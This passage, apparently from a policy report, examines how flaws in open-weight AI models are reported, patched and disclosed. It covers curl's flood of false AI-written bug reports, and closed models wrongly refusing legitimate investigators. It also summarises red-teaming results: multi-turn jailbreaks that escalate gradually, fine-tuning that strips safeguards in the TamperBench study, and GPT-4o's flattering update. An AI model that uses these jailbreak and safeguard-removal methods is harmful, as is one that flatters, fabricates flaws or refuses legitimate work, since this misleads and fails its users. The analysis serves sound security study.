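Reviewers need time to apply any of these standards, and in 2026 AI tools left them much less. The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Its bug bounty, launched in 2019, paid researchers over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that more than 15% of reports used to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent in plausible AI-written reports of problems that didn't exist. He ended the bounty in January 2026.

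Other programmes had the same trouble. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards and paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, closed to submissions in March, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reported that submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks that month, and that most were false or poor.

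Ending the payments got rid of much of the nonsense reporting at curl but didn't reduce the work for long. By April, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, about 15% of reports were real again, but the number of reports had doubled. Better reports also take longer to check. Soon curl was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg spent almost all his time on them.

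By then many of the reports described real bugs that hardly mattered. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

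Reports are more reliable when someone tests them before sending them. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, used AI agents to try to disprove other agents' findings and rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates before contacting any maintainers. Even so, ten AI reviewers unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and no one caught the mistake until another agent ran the code. AISLE (2026), a security company that has people check its AI's findings, says curl accepted 28 of the 29 it submitted in August.

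Developers of open-weight models will probably face a harder version of this problem. A reviewer can reject a report about code that doesn't exist, but a report of a bad model output is usually true, since the model did produce it. Such outputs are also easy to produce in bulk, as the DEF CON judges found when they offered $50 for each. Asking for a success rate over a stated number of attempts would discourage bulk reports, and the developer could check the rate by running the same test.

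### A developer grading reports on its own model

A developer that judges reports about its own model has reasons to be strict. Rejecting a report saves the bounty and the cost of a repair, and keeps an embarrassing entry out of the record. The developer can do this without lying, by calling the problem already known, minor, intended or out of scope. It can also edit the model card, as Ai2 did. Ai2's event is probably weak evidence of how a commercial developer would behave, because its organisers wanted to learn how to handle reports and had deliberately set OLMo up to fail.

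Workload can make a reviewer stricter even when reputation has nothing to do with it. Stenberg says that curl has raised the bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, partly to cope with the flood of reports. The line between a vulnerability and a bug was never exact. In April he confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug (*Daniel's week*, April 18, 2026). A fall in the number of confirmed flaws can therefore mean that the software has improved or that tired reviewers have raised the bar.

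There is also some evidence that reviewers consider who sent a report. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports for *From Reviewers' Lens* and found 259 pairs that described much the same problem but got different verdicts. In 60% of the pairs the researcher with the better reputation got the better verdict, and in 25% the other researcher did. The difference may instead arise because established researchers provide better evidence, some of it in videos that the study's text comparison could not read. The reports also concerned ordinary software, where reviewers have firmer standards than for models.

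The main defence of letting developers grade reports is that nobody else knows enough. At DEF CON, the judges noticed that WildGuard was set up wrongly. They also needed legal experts, and had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Zheng and colleagues' results support this argument, because they suggest that it helps a lot to know how a programme has judged past cases. When they asked GPT-5 to review reports, it caught only 28% of the invalid ones. On one common type of report, its catch rate rose from 29% to 86% once it could consult similar reports and the reviewers' reasons for rejecting them.

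But this shows only that the developer should take part in grading, not that it should have the last word. Ai2's staff were the right people to work out why OLMo gave legal advice, but any careful reader could have decided whether the model card appeared to allow it.

Ordinary software already has a check of this kind. Confirmed vulnerabilities get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and curl can issue numbers for its own. Stenberg considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that he couldn't, because a researcher can appeal and someone else will issue the number if the vulnerability is real. Since late October, curl has also handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, so anyone can read its reasoning and object. McGregor and colleagues wanted a similar public database for model flaws. At DEF CON,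 participants could argue with the judges and often did, but McGregor and colleagues describe no appeal to anyone outside the event.

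## What a patch can do once the weights are public

Once a developer accepts that a report describes a flaw, it has to decide what to change. A patch is any change that someone makes after release to remove or reduce a flaw. It may alter the weights, the software around them or only the documentation. The easiest patches to make leave the model unchanged.

### Six kinds of patch

Developers rarely publish what a patch costs, so the costs below are rough judgements.

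| Patch | What changes | Cost to the developer | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained checkpoint | The weights | Anything from a short round of fine-tuning to a whole new training run | Everyone running the old version, who must download and test the new one |
| Add-on to the weights | A small file that loads with the original weights | Some fine-tuning and testing | Everyone running the model |
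| Prompt template | The fixed text around each user's message | Very little | Deployers, hosts and makers of programs that run models |
| Guard model | The separate model that screens inputs or outputs | Training a smaller model | Deployers and hosts, some of whom don't yet run a guard |
| Model card | The advice on what to use the model for | A few hours of writing | Deployers, who must read it and change their products |
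| Withdrawal | Whether new users can download the model | Little money, but lost users and some embarrassment | The developer and any other site that offers copies |

To make a repaired checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), a developer usually fine-tunes the released weights on examples of the behaviour it wants, as IBM does in response to reports about Granite. Zingg and colleagues consider this unreliable and argue that a developer can be certain of removing a vulnerability only by retraining the model from scratch, which few would pay for after a single report. The developer is more likely to leave the repair until the next major version.

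The developer can also publish an adapter, a small file of numbers that adjusts the weights when the model loads. Users then don't have to download the whole model again, but the adapter suits only the weights it was made for, and anyone can leave it out. Zingg and colleagues note that existing editing methods let anyone add a corrected fact to a model in minutes, so a model that names the wrong prime minister is much easier to repair than one that a patient user can get to write fraudulent text.

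A prompt template marks where the user's words begin and end, and often includes standing instructions, such as "ask a patient's age before discussing doses". A developer can rewrite these instructions in an afternoon, but someone running the model at home can delete them. The model also processes them as text, so an attacker can try to counteract them with text of their own. According to CBS News, Mindgard jailbroke Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its standing instructions.

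A guard model is the easiest patch to fit to derivatives because it reads only text, so the same guard can work with the original model, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned one. Sometimes the guard doesn't need retraining. For example, the organisers of the DEF CON event could have made jailbreaks harder by having their software insert a fixed refusal. But anyone who has the weights can still run the model without its guard.

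A new model card doesn't change how existing copies of the model behave. It works only if deployers read it and stop using the model for whatever the card now excludes. Ai2's revised card, for example, excluded legal advice.

Withdrawing a model affects only people who don't already have it, so the developer has to act quickly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

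### Removing a behaviour or hiding it

Suppose a model writes convincing fraudulent bank messages in a less common language, and its developer fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples of refusing. The model now refuses, but it may have either lost the ability to write such messages or kept the ability and learned to recognise requests like those in the examples. A tester who repeats the original attack cannot tell which.

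A patch usually doesn't remove the underlying ability from the model. Casper and colleagues write that once a model has absorbed knowledge, it is hard to remove or change much. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning and "unlearning", training meant to erase particular knowledge, sometimes made a model's vulnerability harder to detect. This can leave the developer worse off than before, because the model now passes the old test and the developer has stopped looking for the vulnerability.

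A light fix can still help. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that models use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in every language, but outside English are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training in more languages reduces the problem. In the example of the bank messages, this training would probably stop most people who just ask the model for one, but it wouldn't stop someone prepared to retrain the model.

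Keeping dangerous material out of the training data can give more durable results. In research by AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. Filtering comes too late for a released model, which has already learned from the data. The evidence for it is also mixed. Casper and colleagues find that it works best for whole technical fields, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests. They also mention an ineffective attempt to filter data for gpt-oss. Filtering would be especially hard to use against fraud, since a model can use the same skills to write genuine and fake bank letters.

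### Tampering with 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well safeguards survive an attacker who has the weights. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security research group, led the work. The team attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters, in nine ways. Eight attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data to imitate an honest developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth interfered with the model's internal state while it was running. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

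An automated judge scored the models' replies to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to replies that were compliant, specific and convincing. But attacks can also make a model less capable. When the team maximized Qwen3-8B's harmfulness, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would be little help to a criminal, so the team counted only attacks that left a model with at least nine-tenths of its original MMLU-Pro score.

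For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. Two larger models tested in a smaller trial were no better protected, with Qwen3-32B reaching 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models it tested as among the most popular open-weight models, but they are small by current standards. The largest version of Qwen 3.8 has 300 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Some also had weak safeguards before anyone tampered with them; Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64. The study tested only defences that work by making a model refuse, so it doesn't show how well filtering the training data would have worked. It does show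 convincingly that refusal training on models like these cannot withstand a determined person who has the weights.

Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The makers of each version had retrained the model by a different method and published the new weights. Two of these fixes, known as TAR and CRL, show what people outside Meta can do to patch its model.

TAR exposes a model to simulated tampering during training so that it learns to resist. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, where lower scores are better, the TAR model's worst score under attack was 0.12 below that of Meta's original, the best result of the five. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few businesses would accept that loss in exchange for somewhat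 better resistance to tampering they don't intend to do.

CRL kept the original model's abilities. It did almost nothing against malicious tampering, with a worst score of 0.87 compared with 0.88 for the original. It did better after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the original. CRL might therefore suit a company that wants to train Llama on its own customer service records without accidentally damaging the safeguards.

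The team also applied seven published defences to three models itself. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

Users can check that a download is genuine by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one the developer published. A version repaired by an outsider will fail that check, just as a sabotaged version would, so users need another reason to trust whoever made it.

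### New faults from a fix

A model trained to refuse more often will sometimes refuse legitimate requests. After the fix for fraudulent bank messages, the model might decline to help a real bank show its customers what a fake looks like. CBS News reports that safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigators after misclassifying their reverse engineering as an attempted attack. Nobody has traced those refusals to a particular patch, but any developer that hardens a model against hacking risks the same result.

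Updates can also introduce faults unrelated to the one they were meant to fix. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't do that for people who had already installed a bad update. But unlike GPT-4o's users, anyone who had kept the old files could go back without waiting for the developer.

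### What it costs to check a fix

Before publishing a patch, the developer has to find out whether the attack works less often. This takes a lot of testing if the attack was already rare. Let p₁ be the attack success rate before the patch and p₂ the rate afterwards. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed on each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

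The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or roughly 2,300 attempts on each version.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Attempts on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
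| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The patch halves the success rate in every row, but proving this takes more work when the flaw is rarer. A computer can easily produce 4,600 replies, but a person who spent a minute marking each would need 77 hours, about two working weeks. An automated judge would be much quicker, but the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed by more than a percentage point about the same replies, so changing the judge could create or hide the whole improvement.

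Those 4,600 replies cover only one attack. If the developer also wants to check whether wrongful refusals have risen from 1% to 2%, it needs another 4,600 replies, this time to harmless requests. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so sending one request 2,300 times tests the fix only for that request. Using the same varied set of requests on both versions usually reduces the number needed.

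The retest also has to use a strong enough attack. Hossain and colleagues adjusted a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B against a deliberately weak fine-tuning attack, and the harmfulness score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. When they attacked at full strength, none of the models they had adjusted in this way scored below 0.82. A developer that had run only the weak test could have announced in good faith that the defence worked. Published research has the same problem. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other people attacked these defences, the best withstood several hundred steps.

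### Getting a fix to the people who need it

App stores and automatic updates deliver patches for ordinary software. Zingg and colleagues point out that models have no established equivalent, and that people who run a model offline may never hear about a patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that its developer cannot guarantee they will adopt an update.

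People who do hear about a patch may have good reasons to ignore it. Many deployers pin their software to one version of a model, so that it changes only when they decide to change it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends open weights to scientists partly because a fixed version allows reliable comparisons, whereas a new version might behave differently. Similarly, a hospital that has spent three months testing a model would have to repeat much of that testing to install a patch for a jailbreak that its doctors will never attempt.

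Compressed copies need patches of their own. Someone has to compress the repaired weights, check that the fix survived the loss of precision and publish the result. If the person who made a popular 4-bit version has stopped maintaining it, its users will have no patched copy to update to.

Derivatives are harder still to patch. A law firm that has fine-tuned a model on its own contracts would lose that training if it swapped in the repaired weights. A repair adapter made for the original model might do little on the firm's version, or damage it. The firm has to fine-tune the repaired model on the contracts again and then test the result. To do that, it needs to know which model it started from. Casper and colleagues describe open-weight models passing through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several countries, so the firm may have started from a derivative of a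 derivative.

Nobody can count the old copies on private machines, but some servers are visible from outside. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public internet daily for a year from February 2025 for openly reachable servers that used Ollama to run models, and found 152,137 addresses. For each of five known security holes in Ollama, they identified the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Depending on the hole, 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded and 30% to 65% had disappeared.

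These were fixes to the Ollama program. They are easier to install than new weights and they protect the server's owner, so patches to a model might be installed less often. But someone who leaves a server open to the whole internet is probably careless about updates too. Xu and colleagues also tracked addresses rather than machines, so an owner who upgraded and moved to a new address would count as having disappeared. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a hospital or a bank would upgrade.

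The study also shows how easily a developer could overestimate the success of a patch. The share of servers with one of the holes fell from 61% to 41% in the two months after the fix came out, but almost no owners had patched. Old servers had gone offline and new ones had appeared with the newer version. Even if a repaired model gets many downloads, they may likewise come from new users, while the old copies run on unchanged.

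The models on these servers changed slowly as well. Xu and colleagues saw Llama 3 on 360 of the 362 days for which they had data, and it remained among the ten most common models even though Meta had released versions 3.1 and 3.2.

Professional hosts can update more easily, but their customers often want the old version. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers requests to hosted open-weight models in the last three months of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, counted together, received 32% of the requests to the model families shown, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 received about 25%. Of the 29 hosts in the sample, 23 offered V3 and R1. Li and colleagues think customers may stay with a version because they have already tested it and adjusted their prompts to it. The data come from one company's service, AI Ping, so the shares may be quite different elsewhere.

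Turnover seems to be getting faster, at least among scientists. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 language models, open and closed, through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Use peaked four years after release for models from 2019, and a year and a half after release for models from 2023. Papers come out months after the work, so the real peaks probably came somewhat earlier. Even so, most of a month-old model's scientific users have yet to start using it. A developer that quickly replaces the official download can therefore protect many people, although it can do little about the copies people have already downloaded.

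### Whom a patch protects

Zingg and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even if every honest user installed every patch. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A patch protects the people who install it. With ordinary software, they are usually the people the flaw would have hurt, so they want the patch. The vendor can also pester them, or make the program refuse to run until they install it.
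2. When someone misuses a model on their own machine, the person running it is the attacker and the victim is somebody else.
3. The attacker has no reason to install a patch that makes the model less useful to them, and nobody can take the old copy away.
4. The victim gains nothing when honest people install the patch, because the attacker doesn't need their copies.

The patch therefore does not protect the victims of misuse. The third premise is hard to dispute once the attacker has the weights. The second is true of only some flaws. Zingg and colleagues apply the argument just to attacks such as jailbreaks, so the table below tests it on a wider range of flaws.

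| Flaw | Who runs the model | Who is harmed | Does a patch protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: hostile text in a web page or email hijacks the model | An honest user or deployer | Usually that user or the deployer's customers | Yes, if the user or deployer installs it and it works |
| False output, such as a wrong dose | An honest user or deployer | The user, or someone who relies on them | Yes, on the same condition |
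| Data leakage: the model repeats private information from its training | Anyone, including a snoop | The person the information is about | Only on copies whose operators install it; a snoop can keep the old weights |
| Backdoor: a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | An honest user or deployer | Usually that user or the deployer's customers | Yes, if the replacement weights really are clean, which is hard to establish |
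| Misuse jailbreak | The attacker at home, or a host or deployer whose service the attacker uses | A third party | No at home; yes on a service that installs it, until the attacker goes elsewhere |
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | The attacker, or an honest company that does it by accident | A third party, or the company's users | No against the attacker; perhaps against the accident |

A patch can't stop an attacker who runs a private copy of the model, because the attacker can keep using the unpatched weights. Patches for prompt injection and false output work much as they do for ordinary software, though the person harmed may have to rely on someone else to install them, as a patient relies on a clinic. Whether a patch can stop a jailbreak depends on who controls the weights. If someone jailbreaks a shop's chatbot, the shop can patch the model and stop them.

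After release, a report on prompt injection can lead to a patch that protects every deployer who installs it. A report on a jailbreak also helps deployers, but it doesn't stop people from running the unpatched model at home to plan a crime. Developers should take this difference into account when they decide what to pay testers for. Zingg and colleagues conclude that a developer has to check a model's security before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

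One of three good replies to the argument is that many people, including criminals, use models through hosts, which can install patches and close accounts. This reply is most persuasive for the largest models, which few individuals have the hardware to run. But an attacker needs only one host that still offers the old version, and Li and colleagues' figures suggest that many hosts would. The attacker could also rent a powerful server and load the old weights onto it.

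Another reply is that casual misusers take whatever version they find first. Someone who asks a model for a scam message on impulse may give up when it refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes removing a model from hosting platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. The barrier is weaker than that suggests, however, because Hugging Face also lists thousands of abliterated models. Patches and withdrawals probably stop many of the least determined misusers, who are also the least likely to cause a catastrophe.

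The last reply is that findings improve later models. Zingg and colleagues accept this, and point out that much of what researchers know about attacks on language models, including closed ones, comes from work on open weights. They still think attackers have the advantage overall, because repairs are expensive and the old version remains available. How much its availability matters depends on the danger. An old model will probably become somewhat less useful for hacking as defenders fix the weaknesses it can find, but one that can help someone make a pathogen will be just as helpful in ten years.

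Much of the technology industry is more hopeful. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, urged American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including IBM, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Hugging Face and Ollama. They argue that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams", and compare them to open-source software, which outsiders have examined and improved for decades.

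The signatories are right that open weights help people find flaws. Ye and Jasmine C. could not have explained their attack on gpt-oss-20b without the weights. The claim that open weights also help people fix flaws is harder to defend. Many teams can each repair their own copy and, as TAR and CRL show, publish the results. But a fix to open-source software can go into the next update and reach nearly everyone, and the signatories don't explain how a repaired model would do that. They also acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

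Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and said his company had never asked for a ban. But he rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it at least as likely that they make it harder. Both sides have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories make money from open ones. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, when the developer still has the only copy and can repair it for everyone.

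## Who gains and who loses when a flaw is published

A developer cannot install a patch on other people's machines, so the people running its model also need to know that the flaw exists. After a flaw is found, one of four things usually happens. The developer may keep the finding private and leave the flaw in place, fix the flaw without saying so, or fix it and publish an account. In the fourth case, somebody publishes the finding while the flaw is still there. The entries below are judgements about who gains and who loses in a typical case, since nobody has measured these effects.

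| Party | Kept private, not fixed | Fixed without announcement | Fixed and published | Published, not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Saves the cost of a repair and avoids bad press; looks worse if an outsider finds the flaw later | Pays for the repair and gets no credit | Pays for the repair and admits a fault; may gain trust | Loses reputation and perhaps customers; may learn of a flaw it had missed |
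| Tester | Keeps any fee or bounty; gets no public credit | The same, and may never hear of the fix | Keeps any payment and gains credit | Gains publicity, often without a fee; may anger the developer |
| Host or deployer | Learns nothing and keeps running the flawed model | Safer only if it happens to update | Knows why it should update; pays to test the new version | Can add a filter or change models, at its own expense |
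| User of a product | Stays exposed without knowing it | Safer if the product's maker updates | The same, and can ask whether it has | Can take more care, but faces more attackers |
| Victim of misuse | Exposed to anyone who finds the flaw alone | Exposed to anyone with an old copy | The same, and more people know about the flaw | Exposed to more people who know about the flaw |
| Attacker | Gains nothing without finding the flaw too | Can compare the two versions to find the flaw | Learns what works on old copies | Learns what works on every copy |
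| Rival developer | Gains nothing | Can make the same comparison | Can check its own model for the flaw | The same, and can mention the flaw to customers |

Fixing a flaw quietly works well for a closed model, because the developer replaces the weights for everyone. With an open-weight model, attackers can learn more from a quiet fix than deployers do. Deployers have no particular reason to install the new version, while an attacker can download both versions, send them the same requests and look for the ones that only the old version answers. This is slower than comparing source code, which people can read, but a determined attacker could automate it.

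A developer can gain trust by admitting a flaw because some people reward openness to testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, put OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it works with a range of outside testers. Mistral, which develops open-weight models, came last overall.

### What testers want

A contracted firm earns its fee whether or not anyone publishes the findings, so it loses only some publicity if they stay secret. A bounty hunter gets paid if the developer accepts the report, and also has a reputation to protect. Zheng and colleagues found that researchers with better reputations tended to get better verdicts on HackerOne, which gives bounty hunters a reason to stay on good terms with the platform, and perhaps to keep quiet when a developer asks.

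Few entrants in open contests can win a prize, so money can't explain most of the work. Recognition was probably part of the appeal of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest, and both MCML and ndurner publicised how well they had done. Academics also need publications, so they lose more than contractors do when a developer keeps a finding private.

Security companies can use a published finding as advertising. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes tests by two such companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Semgrep tested how well systems find a common kind of access-control mistake in code, using a score that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own product scored 53% to 61%. On Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Graphistry's software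 running Claude Opus solved 35.

Each company's product beat GLM-5.2 on the company's own test. The products may well be good, since they were built for this kind of work, but a buyer would want independent test results. Both companies also reported that a freely downloadable model did about as well as some expensive closed ones. This is useful to know and doesn't obviously help them sell anything.

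Customers sometimes pay for tests too. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which it had commissioned from another firm, Superagent. Such a customer wants to know which model to use and has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result.

### Cisco's test of eight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco attacked eight open-weight models from eight developers. Cisco is a networking company that also sells AI security software, and the team ran the attacks with one of its products, AI Validation.

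The testers first ran single-turn attacks, sending each model 1,024 hostile prompts from Cisco's private collection with no follow-up. For the multi-turn attacks, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to hold conversations with each model, typically of five to ten turns. These conversations covered 96 malicious aims and used five strategies, such as starting with harmless questions and escalating gradually, with GPT-3.5 Turbo adjusting its messages to the replies. The testers also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether each conversation had achieved its aim.

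| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Multi-turn divided by single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
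| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

On average, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with a single prompt and 64% of the time over a conversation. Chang and colleagues think the developers' priorities explain much of the difference between models. Meta, for example, expects deployers to add their own safeguards, while Google emphasised safety in training Gemma. But Gemma was by far the smallest model tested, with about a billion parameters, and it did worse than average against single prompts. It may have resisted long conversations partly because it was too limited to follow them or to produce anything harmful. Chang and colleagues suggest testing several sizes of the same model, which would help separate the two explanations.

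Cisco advises companies to put third-party guardrails around open-weight models, test them regularly and consider "professional AI security solutions". It sells products or services for all three. When it later published a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, it said it had built its AI Defense product for precisely this challenge.

Cisco also tests models under contract. Its subsidiary Robust Intelligence did so for IBM, which has not published the findings. The public therefore knows far more about how Mistral's model performed against Cisco's tools than about how IBM's did.

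### When the tester sells the remedy

Cisco has an interest in selling guardrails, which can affect which models it tests, which attacks it tries, how it describes the results and whether it publishes dull ones. Chang and colleagues say, for instance, that multi-turn attacks were 2 to 10 times as successful as single-turn ones, but their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5. Cisco's interest doesn't make its measurements false, because a model's replies don't depend on who employs the tester.

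The sales argument also goes further than the evidence. The study shows that these models often fail in long conversations, but Chang and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks with a guardrail in place, so their results don't show whether Cisco's product, or any other, would have stopped them.

Other evidence supports the main finding. The low single-turn attack success rate for gpt-oss-20b roughly matches OpenAI's own tests, in which the model refused 96% to 98% of jailbreak attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026), an academic benchmark, also shows that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims, and that the gap widened as the conversations got longer.

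The exact percentages are much less reliable. In Cisco's later test, attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 14.2% of the time with single prompts and 79.6% over several turns, both about twice the earlier rates. Figures from different tests aren't reliably comparable, even when the same company ran them.

A fairer comparison would give both kinds of attack the same number of tries. Seven independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 62% of the time, close to the multi-turn average of 64%. More tries might account for much of the gap, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation gives 61% for Qwen, which reached 86%, and 69% for Gemma, which reached 26%. Chang and colleagues propose repeating the single prompts three and five times in future work.

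The paper also needs to clarify whether it held 499 conversations in total or with each model. It gives 499 as the total "across all models", which would be about 62 for each and would put a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b's 39.7%. But trying five strategies on 96 aims takes 480 conversations, so 499 may be the number for each model, which would make the margin about 4 points.

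People could grade a sample of the replies to check GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgement. Cisco could also share its private prompts with an outside laboratory that promised not to publish them, and let it rerun the test. To test the sales argument, that laboratory would run the attacks with no guardrail, with Cisco's and with a free one, and count how many harmless requests each guardrail blocked.

Non-profits have started to compare models under identical conditions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers four leading models and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate because it already accounts for repeated attempts.

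### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026 without a commission from Z.ai. It tested the model on offensive hacking and dual-use biology (knowledge that could help with either medicine or weapons), and compared its ability and refusals with those of closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, so the hacking comparison with Claude is incomplete.

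For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government testing centre, downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten long tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 does have safeguards, but they seem to respond more to how a request sounds than to what the work involves. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models in the comparison and fewer than the other Chinese ones.

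SaferAI and CAISI also have interests, though they weren't using these results to sell a guardrail. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and the finding supports his case. CAISI is part of the US government and was assessing a Chinese company, but it also reported results in Z.ai's favour, including that none of the publicly available attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent.

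A low refusal rate also helps some users. Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, during the July break-in. SaferAI's count of refusals doesn't separate those that would have stopped a criminal from those that would have stopped someone like these investigators.

Z.ai had a lot to lose. According to CAISI, its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January to $65 billion by mid-July, though its revenue the year before was only $105 million. The Next Web reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer questions from TechCrunch, which had covered SaferAI's findings.

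Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also brought in vetted security partners and published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. It had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. Public criticism may have contributed to the change, but Z.ai's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking, and no evidence connects the delay to SaferAI.

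The extra testing didn't produce strong safeguards. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to that report either.

### What rivals gain

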